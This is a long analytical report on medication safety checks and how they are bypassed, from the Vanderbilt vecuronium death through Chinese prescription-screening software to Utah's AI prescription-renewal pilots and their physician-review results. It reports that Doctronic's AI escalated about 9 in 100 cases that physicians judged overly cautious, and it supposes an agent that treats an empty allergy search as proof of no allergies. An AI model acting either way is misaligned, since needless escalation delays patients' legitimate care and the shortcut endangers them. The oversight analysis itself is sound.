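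Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed. Vaught turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions and never read the name on the front. She also missed or misunderstood a warning on the vial's metal collar that it held a paralysing agent. She injected the drug and left. The hospital's drug policy did not specify how staff should monitor a patient afterwards. A technician who looked in by camera saw that Murphey's eyes were closed and assumed she was resting; the picture was too blurred to show whether her chest was moving. After 25 to 30 minutes, a hospital transporter found her unresponsive. Staff restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage and died the next day after doctors withdrew life support. Another nurse discovered the mistake when Vaught handed her the used vial.

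The pharmacist had reviewed the right order and made the right decision, but the override let Vaught withdraw a drug without matching it to that order. Most of the remaining safeguards were warnings, and all of them relied on Vaught suspecting that she had the wrong drug. She was sure it was Versed, so she had little reason to read the label closely. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault, here a mistaken belief, defeats several safeguards at once.

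Vaught said the hospital had made overrides routine. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*, she told the state nursing board that staff used them every day because a new records system was delaying the cabinets. Another former Vanderbilt nurse testified to the same delays. By Vaught's account in Becker's Hospital Review, Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. Vanderbilt has not confirmed or denied that overrides were widespread. If Vaught was right, nurses would have seen the red box often, which would have made it a poor warning of danger.

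The hospital did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and told the medical examiner's office that the death was natural. The error became public only because of an anonymous tip, so a lack of reported deaths elsewhere is weak evidence that overrides are safe. A jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reports that she received three years' probation. State health officials had concluded that Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility" but did not penalise it. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, objected that the prosecution had ignored system failures such as the two-letter search and the unsafe storage of vecuronium.

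### What hospitals and manufacturers changed

Many of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' recommendations make the wrong drug harder to reach. The institute advised hospitals to remove paralysing drugs from wards that do not routinely need them and keep them elsewhere in sealed kits or locked pockets. It also advised them to limit overrides to a few medicines, have a second clinician check certain removals at the cabinet, and scan the barcode before giving any drug, in every department. It asked hospitals to review overrides daily and monitor sedated patients. It also recommended that cabinet searches cover brand and generic names together and require at least five letters.

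Michael Cohen, the institute's president emeritus, argues that requiring staff to type five letters of a drug's name would almost eliminate this kind of mix-up, because few cabinets hold two drugs that begin with the same five letters. Manufacturers were slow to adopt the change. According to KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*, Omnicell added the feature in 2020 but left it off by default. BD raised its minimum to three letters in 2019 and planned to raise it to five in 2022, though hospitals would be able to turn the feature off. Meanwhile, staff reported at least seven more cases in which someone searched with three letters or fewer and gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. One of them, weeks after Vaught's arrest, again involved Versed and vecuronium.

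Some nurses object that the longer search causes dangerous delays. Michelle Lehner, a nurse near Atlanta, could not find the anti-inflammatory Solu-Medrol for almost 20 minutes because she had left out the hyphen. She would rather isolate the few drugs that can kill quickly than slow the search for all the others. Hospitals can do both, but her proposal has the advantage of limiting the delay to the most dangerous drugs. Her experience also explains why overrides exist, since a check that blocks an urgent medicine can itself cause harm.

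### Orders that software releases

Autoverification is a more deliberate bypass, because the hospital decides in advance which orders can skip the pharmacist. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, American inspectors expect a pharmacist to review all hospital orders beforehand, with few exceptions, such as emergencies in which waiting could harm the patient. A hospital therefore needs a good reason for each type of order it releases. A rule might, for example, release a single ordinary dose of paracetamol for an adult in the emergency department if the software finds no allergy or interaction, and hold all other orders for a pharmacist.

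A hospital can instead list the orders that a pharmacist must review. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes how Jourdan and colleagues used software to pick out high-risk and restricted drugs for review. The choice of list matters most for cases that nobody foresaw. A new drug that isn't on the review list is released without a pharmacist seeing it, whereas a hospital that lists what the software may release sends the drug to a pharmacist until someone adds it to the list.

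Jourdan and colleagues estimated that their targeted review would have prevented 73 days of intensive care, 74 days in a monitored unit and 66 ordinary hospital days over six months, and saved €5.09 for every euro spent. Those estimates cover only the orders that pharmacists saw, but a hospital needs to know how much harm came from the rest before it releases orders automatically.

The most useful study would compare errors and injuries before and after a hospital switched on autoverification, but there is little good evidence of that kind. Babcock and Nelson's comparison at Vanderbilt, for instance, estimated the time saved. Hospitals have adopted autoverification largely because they reasonably assume that a pharmacist adds little to a simple order for a low-risk drug.

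### Technicians who check the product

In some pharmacies, a technician rather than a pharmacist checks that another technician has filled a prescription correctly. This practice, called "tech-check-tech", delegates the product check but leaves the pharmacist's review in place. *Documenting the evolution of the relationship* cites a review of studies in which technicians were about as accurate as pharmacists.

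That result is plausible because the task has a clear right answer, which the technician can find by comparing the prescription, the label and the tablets. However, technicians could have similar overall accuracy to pharmacists and still catch fewer errors. At the 1.7% error rate that observers found in American pharmacies, a checker who approved every prescription without looking would be right 98.3% of the time.

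Technicians also do well at collecting information. In Canadian hospitals, trained technicians compiled lists of patients' medicines as accurately and completely as pharmacists. *Roles and impact of pharmacy technicians on hospital wards* found 11 studies of this work, which together showed more accurate and complete medication histories. In one of them, 860 prescribing errors came to light. Prescribers still decided what to do about them, and they accepted and corrected 96%.

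### Automated screening in Chinese hospitals

The largest dataset on software that releases prescriptions comes from a Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2.56 million prescriptions that the hospital's doctors issued in 2024. The software applies fixed rules that its developers drew from drug labels, guidelines and past prescriptions. A prescription that satisfies them goes straight to pricing and dispensing. The software flagged 4.84% of these prescriptions as "irrational", a term that covers unsuitable doses, quantities and indications as well as duplicated drugs.

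What happened next depended on the level of the alert:

| Alert level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The hospital reserved the mandatory level for certain rules, so the three groups contain different problems and the alert level does not explain the whole difference. Still, reminders that required no response stopped almost nothing.

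Pharmacists saw very few of these cases. If a doctor gave a reason for ignoring a warning while a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond, and no response counted as approval. Of the 1,384 prescriptions that reached a pharmacist, 295 timed out, and 221 of those were issued. When pharmacists answered in time, they objected to about one prescription in five. If the prescriptions that timed out were similar, pharmacists would have objected to roughly 60 of them. Doctors rejected 60 of the objections pharmacists did make, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead.

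One faulty rule weakened the screening more than all the time-outs did. Early in 2024 the software was flagging two to four prescriptions a month for an unsuitable dose of mometasone, a steroid nasal spray. In April, pharmacists revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Doctors are unlikely to have changed their habits so suddenly, so the software had probably been counting thousands of similar prescriptions as rational every month. Some may reflect only confusion over whether a dose means one nostril or both, since Tang and colleagues identify dosing for paired organs as a particular difficulty.

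The same weakness affects the study's main result, a rise in rational prescriptions from 95.23% to 96.79%. The software's rules define what is rational, so a prescription with a problem that the rules miss still counts as rational. The researchers also did not measure harm to patients or the problems staff caught later in the dispensary.

Other Chinese hospitals keep more of the human check. At one online hospital in western China, pharmacists used screening software but reviewed all 552,121 prescriptions and rejected 14.7% of them. *Implementation and evaluation of whole-course-based Internet Hospital Outpatient Pharmacy Services* reports that a further check at dispensing found only six mistakes in those reviews, including one involving a blood-pressure prescription for 0.01 of a tablet. The true number may be higher because the hospital counted only mistakes found at dispensing. The online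 hospital in *Artificial intelligence-based internet hospital pharmacy services in China* required that every prescription its AI approved in testing be correct before launch, but it still kept pharmacist review.

### Limits on AI prescriptions in China

Chinese authorities regulate AI more strictly in online medicine than in screening inside hospitals. The National Health Commission's *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知* (2022) forbids AI from replacing the doctor in an online consultation and bans automatically generated prescriptions. In 2025, Hunan province issued its own ban on AI-written prescriptions, which also covers internet hospitals (Zou, 2025, *Hunan bars use of AI to prescribe medicines*).

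Online pharmacies in China made prescriptions very easy to get. City News Service's *New Guidelines Take Aim at Online Prescription Drug Sales* describes an office worker who answered a few questions from a chatbot and had an asthma inhaler on its way within minutes. In May 2026 the national drug regulator issued guidelines that bar platforms from using AI to review, approve or renew prescriptions, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026). Cisema's *China Tightens Compliance Expectations for Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026) adds that platforms must detect and block prescriptions written by AI. The guidelines are not formal law, but they make existing law easier to enforce.

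China's rules also allow AI tools to assist, provided that a licensed pharmacist remains responsible for the review. The protection this gives depends on the pharmacist's workload. A draft had recommended a limit of 300 prescriptions a day for each reviewer, or about a minute and a half per prescription over an eight-hour shift. The final version specifies only a "reasonable range", according to the summary in Caixin's *China Tightens Rules on Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026). A pharmacist with thousands of prescriptions to approve could formally comply while doing little more than confirming the software's answers.

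The regulator imposed its ban in response to invalid prescriptions, weak checks and aggressive marketing. The ban therefore reflects a judgement about who should be responsible, and does not show that AI reviews prescriptions worse than pharmacists do.

### From rules and technicians to language-model agents

Delegation has the best record where the task is narrow and the checker can compare two things directly, as a technician does with a label and a vial. It also helps if doubtful cases go to someone with the time and authority to stop them. At Vanderbilt, the override gave access to a lethal drug that no doctor had ordered, and the safeguards that followed could warn the nurse but not stop her. The Shanghai hospital had people available for doubtful cases but let prescriptions through when those people were slow to answer. There are too few cases to tell how much each condition matters.

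Vaught's search failed because the cabinet listed the drug under another name, and she responded by using a broader permission. An AI agent that looks up a patient's allergies and gets an empty result could make a similar mistake by trying a less reliable source or by treating the empty result as proof that there are no allergies. Its designers can prevent this the way a cabinet manufacturer can, by limiting which actions are available after a failed search, which would be a stronger safeguard than a written warning in the agent's instructions.

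The accuracy figures apply much less well to language models. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same data, and a pharmacist who finds a mistake can read the rule and correct it, as happened with the nasal spray. A language model has the advantage that it can interpret a free-text note that no rule covers. But its answer may change with the wording of the note, and no single line can be edited to correct an error. Changing the model or its instructions to fix one error can also alter its other answers, so the operator would have to test it again.

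Technicians' results are an even weaker guide to how a renewal agent would perform. Trained technicians made a physical comparison, whereas renewal requires judging whether a treatment still suits the patient. Technicians also have different blind spots, and each person's affects only the prescriptions that person checks. A model used in thousands of pharmacies would repeat the same error in all of them, much as the faulty mometasone rule did throughout one hospital.

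All four arrangements also left prescribing to people. Even at Vanderbilt, the doctor had ordered a suitable drug, and the harm came from what happened afterward. The Utah pilots, by contrast, test software in the prescriber's role.

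## How the Utah systems renew a prescription, step by step

Utah tests AI prescribing in a *regulatory sandbox*, an arrangement in which a government suspends certain rules for a company while the company tests a product under agreed conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the sandbox. The Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors and pharmacists, must also approve the sandbox's prescribing agreements.

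The first of these agreements was with Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All three parties signed it in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft". Doctronic wrote the most detailed part, Schedule B, as its proposal to the state, and must follow it. The AI may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but may not start a treatment or change a dose.

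### From the request to the pharmacy

The woman taking lisinopril could use this service, because her medicine is on Doctronic's *formulary*, the list of medicines the system may handle. Suppose she has run out of refills and cannot see her doctor for weeks. She opens Doctronic's website and creates an account. Before discussing her request, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with an AI, how the company will use her data and how she can complain to the state. She has to acknowledge this notice. She can ask for a human doctor at any point.

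An outside service then verifies her identity to a federal standard. This stops one person from collecting several renewals through several accounts. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), the system also confirms that she is in Utah.

Next, she photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, dose and prescribing details and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If the software cannot identify her, match the name or read the prescription, the AI tells her it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. Under Schedule B, the AI does not refer her to a clinician at this point, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a mismatch in identity or records among the events after which a person should take over the case. Doctronic's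 description of the service, updated in July 2026, does not mention the photograph, so the company may have changed this step.

After confirming her identity and prescription, the system searches Surescripts for the latest version of the prescription. Surescripts is a national network that carries electronic prescriptions and holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If her doctor has since moved her from 10 mg to 20 mg, the record should show a newer prescription that conflicts with her bottle. The system must then *escalate* the case, or pass it to a human clinician licensed in Utah. Schedule B has no rule for a search that finds nothing, so it is unclear whether the AI would escalate or carry on.

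The AI then questions her about her health. Schedule B divides this interview into eight parts:

1. the exact medicine, dose, frequency and way of taking it;
2. the condition it treats;
3. how well it is working;
4. side effects, or a change in how she responds to it;
5. interactions with her other medicines and supplements;
6. recent illnesses, changes in long-term conditions, and whether she has had the appropriate monitoring tests;
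7. allergies, including new ones;
8. symptoms related to the medicine or the condition.

The fifth and sixth parts matter most for the lisinopril patient. If she mentions the spironolactone her cardiologist prescribed, or the Surescripts record lists it, the system has the information it needs to detect the interaction. Doctronic uses First Databank, a commercial drug database, to screen for interactions, allergies and other reasons to avoid a drug. But the sixth part covers only whether she has had her blood tests, so she could truthfully answer yes without knowing that her potassium was high.

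The AI uses clinical guidelines to decide whether to renew, based on her answers and the fill record. It must escalate if the case falls outside those guidelines, the information conflicts, her condition suggests a complication from the medicine, or the case exceeds a preset complexity threshold. Schedule B does not give the thresholds. Doctronic also promises software that monitors for dangerous situations as they arise and a language model that reviews every conversation. Both checks are automated, and a person becomes involved only if one of them raises an alarm.

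If the AI approves the renewal, the system sends an electronic prescription to the Utah pharmacy the patient has chosen. During the first phase of the pilot, a doctor must approve the prescription before the system sends it. The patient can renew this way only a limited number of times before she has to see a clinician, in person or by video. Under Schedule B, the limit depends on the accepted standard of care for each medicine.

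### The missing medical record

The AI does not have to see her medical chart at any point in this process. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May of that year, considered whether it should have to. The memorandum lists what a fill record lacks, including blood results, blood-pressure readings, diagnoses that a patient may not volunteer, and notes from recent visits. A prescription may also still look active in the dispensing data after a doctor has stopped the drug at a recent appointment. If the lisinopril patient's doctor had stopped the drug because of her potassium, the AI might learn of it only from her.

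The office considered three options. It could forbid renewals unless Doctronic retrieved the patient's record or one of its clinicians first saw the patient by video. It could require Doctronic to recommend one of those steps, on the first or second visit, and to record why a patient refused. Or it could leave the process unchanged. The office recommended the second option. It worried that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of Utah adults.

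Its main argument was that ordinary renewals often rest on just as little information. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests with limited review of each patient, and Utah pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill of many medicines from the pharmacy's own records. The memorandum conceded, however, that a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and that a full history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

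The office also argued, less convincingly, that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which a chart would matter most. But the formulary includes lisinopril, spironolactone and the diabetes drug metformin, which the same memorandum cites as a medicine for which kidney tests are relevant. Doctronic's July description of the service does not mention retrieving medical records, so the recommendation may not have taken effect by then.

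### What the pharmacist still does

Every renewal must reach the pharmacist clearly marked as coming from an AI. It also names a licensed physician, who is responsible for it even if the AI made the decision under a protocol that physicians set. The pharmacist then does the usual review, and the pharmacy still has to fill the prescription and check the product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that it designs the renewal pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible.

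A pharmacist with a concern can escalate any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician through a direct line that the company must provide. The pharmacist can also ask for the original prescriber's details, which Doctronic collects when it verifies the prescription. Contacting the prescriber might be more useful for the lisinopril patient, because her own doctor may have her potassium result, while Doctronic's physician may know only what she told the AI.

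Schedule B requires Doctronic to log each step of the AI's reasoning but does not require it to send the pharmacist the log or the patient's answers. The pharmacist therefore learns that an AI approved the renewal but may not learn what it asked the patient.

### Three phases of physician review

The agreement withdraws the prescriber's check in three phases. In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The physician assesses whether the renewal is appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, and how well it screened for interactions and assessed symptoms. If the physician disagrees with the AI, a second physician examines the case, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

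In phase two, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every one afterwards, an arrangement called "human on the loop". State officials expect the review to come soon after the prescription, but Schedule B sets no deadline. If a patient collected her tablets the next morning and the physician later found a problem, the physician might have to call her and tell her to stop taking them. The pharmacist would be the first health professional to see the renewal and the only one who could stop it before she got the medicine.

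In phase three, physicians review a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the whole system's performance every year. For at least nine renewals in ten, the prescriber would not be involved unless someone escalated the case, though the pharmacist still would be.

Schedule B lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but gives no pass marks. In phase one, Doctronic must measure the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed.

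The original agreement and early press reports differ on when phase one ends. Schedule B applies phase one to the first 250 patients in total. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico in January 2026, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. That report is now close to correct because the state has changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group and the office has approved the move.

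The new rule is much stricter. Under the old one, successful renewals of allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs could have released blood thinners from advance review. The original formulary sorts its medicines into nine classes. If the state uses those classes as its groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the last group can advance. Groups of drugs that patients seldom request could stay in phase one for a long time. The groups are still broad, though. The cardiovascular class contains both cholesterol drugs and spironolactone, so experience with cholesterol drugs could still help to release spironolactone.

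Doctronic's public statements describe less oversight than these documents require. In July, Doctronic told patients on its web page that a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal", although the pilot was in phase one and physicians were approving every renewal. In August, Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

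### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that a refill is more than routine paperwork because it requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

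The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the two agencies replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that their suggestions had led to many changes. The directors also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They offered to share the pilot's data and to consult the board on future proposals.

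The reply was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, since phase one still requires a physician's approval, but a weaker answer to the board's main argument about what happens when that approval ends. The directors wrote that the AI would have to prove safe in each phase before moving to the next, and that clinicians would review renewals soon after they were issued in phase two and a random sample in phase three. Neither kind of review could stop an unsafe renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The board also compared the AI with a careful doctor renewing a prescription, while the state's May memorandum compared it with the hurried renewals that many patients actually get.

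Relations improved afterwards. The board set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the state's AI office and comments on new proposals. The state removed two medicines from Doctronic's formulary, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and a headache remedy containing the sedative butalbital. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the AI office's director, Zach Boyd, now wants to involve more outside experts in the pilots.

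### Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health

Utah has since approved three more companies to use AI in prescribing. Legion Health signed its agreement in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Its AI renews only maintenance psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, and may not handle benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. A summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists several *hard stops*, fixed rules that block an action whatever the AI model outputs. If the system detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, it must pass the patient to a clinician immediately.

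The state announced the August AI and Nolla Health pilots on 5 October 2026. August AI's service resembles Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a system that verifies the patient's identity, compares the request with Surescripts data, and screens for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. It may renew only non-controlled maintenance medicines, and only for adults whose condition is stable.

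Nolla's AI goes further because it may write a patient's first prescription. The patient photographs her face from five angles and enters her medical history. The AI scores the severity of her acne and chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Unlike a renewal system, it can't compare the request with a clinician's earlier decision, so it could get the diagnosis wrong as well as the treatment. The state has limited the possible harm by allowing only medicines that patients apply to the skin.

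| | Doctronic | Legion Health | August AI | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | About 190 common drugs | Maintenance psychiatric drugs | Non-controlled maintenance drugs | Eight acne creams and gels |
| May start a treatment | No | No | No | Yes |
| Clinicians review every case before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each group | First 250 requests | First phase | First 100 patients |
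| Clinicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Later phase | Next 400 patients |
| Monthly sample after that | 5–10% | Random sample | Not stated in state or press summaries | At least 10% |
| Agreement with clinicians needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | Benchmarks plus written approval | At least 95%, with no missed hard stop |

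The later agreements are in some ways more specific than Doctronic's. Legion must agree with physicians at a stated rate, which rises once physicians start reviewing prescriptions after they are issued. Nolla's required rate is lower, but two physicians must review each early prescription, and one missed hard stop keeps the pilot from advancing. Nolla also met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

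None of the four companies is publicly known to have moved beyond its first phase. Doctronic was in phase one in April and August 2026 and, Origo reported, was still there in October. Its original 12-month term ended that month, and the state's AI office said it would have to decide on any continuation. Nolla began serving patients on 5 October, and a month later HealthDay still described retrospective physician review as a future stage. HealthDay also described August AI's service as not yet started. Legion has had its agreement since March, but neither the company nor the state appears to have announced a move to phase two.

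## What the Utah results show and how much they can prove

Almost all the published results from Utah concern Doctronic, whose pilot began first. They come from phase one, when doctors still approved every renewal, so they can show how often doctors agreed with the AI but not how patients fare when a renewal goes to the pharmacy without a doctor's approval.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state released figures for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as confirmatory lab results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly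 cautious.

For every 100 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Considered it overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician thus agreed with the AI in about 85 cases out of 100. The six renewals that physicians did not approve matter most for safety, since some may have been unsafe approvals. The nine overly cautious decisions were needless escalations, which took extra time but still sent the patient to a doctor.

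Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommendations, an observed agreement of 91% would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 400, the range would narrow to about 88% to 93%.

Doctronic also cites a figure of 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, this is the share of renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate, with the second physician examining each disputed case. The second physician therefore sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disagreements.

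Doctors often disagree, so a second opinion is a sensible way to check whether an objection was unusual. But this procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had objected. Suppose two physicians each objected to 9% of renewals at random. Both would object to the same renewal less than 1% of the time, and the AI's agreement rate would be over 99%. In Utah, about 3% of the recommendations received neither physician's approval. Some of those renewals probably had real problems, but the second physician may also have been inclined to share the first one's objection if they had read it.

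The choice between the two figures could matter if the state held Doctronic to the standards it set for the newer pilots. A rate of 91% would fall short of both Nolla's standard (95%) and Legion Health's (over 98%), while 97% would meet Nolla's and narrowly miss Legion Health's.

The AI's caution may also change. The state's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would spare some patients a needless escalation but probably also let through some cases that the AI now rightly escalates. The 91% figure might not hold after such a change.

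### Nine months of requests

On 22 October 2026 the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI because of safety concerns.

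Fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests led to a completed renewal. That is at most 26%, far below the 72% that the state reported in May. The two percentages probably measure different things. The 72% seems to cover cases that the AI assessed, while the 2,317 may include requests from people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine outside the formulary. If the AI approved 72% of the cases it assessed, 600 completed renewals would imply about 830 assessed cases, and almost 1,500 requests would have ended without an assessment.

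The pilot has moved slowly partly because few renewals have been completed. Each group of medicines needs 250 filled prescriptions to leave phase one, so at most two groups could have qualified by the end of September.

Nonalgorithmic does not state how many renewals the physicians reviewed, but the other figures give a rough range for the rate of safety disagreements. If physicians reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, the 13 safety disagreements amount to at least 2.2% of them. If the AI recommended renewal for 72% of all 2,317 requests and physicians reviewed every recommendation, the rate is about 0.8%.

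Even 0.8% is 80 per 10,000, twice the highest estimate from the older studies of serious problems that pharmacists catch. But a "safety concern" may be much milder than what those studies called serious. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic, using a published framework for rating medical risk, had graded the disagreements up to then from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". If the 13 cases were similar, few would have led to serious injury. But one exception, such as a blood thinner renewed for someone with a bleeding ulcer, could do more harm than the other 12 combined.

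Physicians could stop all 13 renewals because the pilot was still in phase one.

### Why the 99.2% figure does not measure renewal safety

Doctronic had no published results on renewals when it applied to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Its proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations that compared its AI with board-certified clinicians. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the company's scientists wrote the paper and nobody had independently reviewed it.

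In urgent care, a clinician diagnoses a new complaint, such as a sore throat, and decides how to treat it. In a renewal, another clinician has already chosen the treatment, and the task is to find out whether it has become unsafe or stopped working. For example, a woman taking lisinopril may feel well while her potassium rises. An AI could match doctors in every urgent-care case without ever having to decide whether a renewal should wait for a blood test.

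The two percentages also suggest that matching the treatment plan was a fairly easy test. The leading diagnoses differed in about 95 of the 500 cases, but the plans differed in only four. So in at least 91 cases, the AI and the clinician disagreed about the most likely illness, yet the researchers counted their plans as aligned. That can be reasonable, since many minor infections are treated with the same rest and fluids. Long-term medicines leave less room for error. Continuing lisinopril can be right for one patient and dangerous for another with the same blood pressure but a higher potassium level.

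Experts also reviewed the cases in which the diagnoses differed, and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. The clinician is not always right, so some disagreements count unfairly against the AI. But this is still a comparison of opinions, and the proposal includes no results on what happened to the patients afterwards.

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic could have produced such data without risk to anyone by running the AI on old renewal requests with known outcomes.

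### What agreement with a physician measures

Utah's regulators use agreement as a main measure of performance. In its April reply to the medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce invited the board to help examine agreement rates and escalations. Nolla must also report how often its AI agrees with the reviewing physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

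There are good reasons to compare the AI's decisions with a physician's. The AI is taking over a physician's task, and the physician's opinion is available as soon as the review is finished, whereas an injury may take months to appear.

The agreement rate has a weakness because Doctronic's physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the lisinopril patient's chart contained a high potassium result that the AI never saw, the reviewing physician might not see it either. Both would then approve the renewal, and the case would raise the agreement rate. The requests for lab results suggest that some reviewers noticed missing information. Others may have noticed and approved anyway, as doctors sometimes do with routine refills.

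The state argues that ordinary renewals often rest on just as little information. That is a fair point for patients who would otherwise get a hurried renewal from a clinician they don't know. But when a patient's own doctor would have checked the chart, agreement with a physician who doesn't have it is too low a standard.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, similarly argued in a letter to Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to use independently. It wanted evaluators to check whether the AI misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies refills, or performs worse for underserved groups.

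The college also warned of automation bias. The physicians in the pilot reviewed a recommendation the AI had already made, so they may have agreed with it more readily than if they had first reached their own decision. Doctronic could test for this by asking some physicians to decide from the same interview without seeing the AI's conclusion.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, told the Associated Press that the opposition comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Doctors do have an interest in who may prescribe, but that doesn't affect whether a reviewer can detect a problem that the information they are given doesn't show.

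An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. Two systems could each disagree with physicians on 3% of renewals, one mostly over allergy tablets and the other mostly over blood thinners. They would score the same, although the second would be far more dangerous. Separate results for each group of medicines, with a grade for the possible harm, would show the difference.

### The reviewers and the patients

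The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals for the five-month results worked with the company. They objected often enough to show that they were not approving everything, but the company benefits when they agree with its AI. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a commentary by the health-policy scholar Michelle Mello, who noted that there was little information about the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation.

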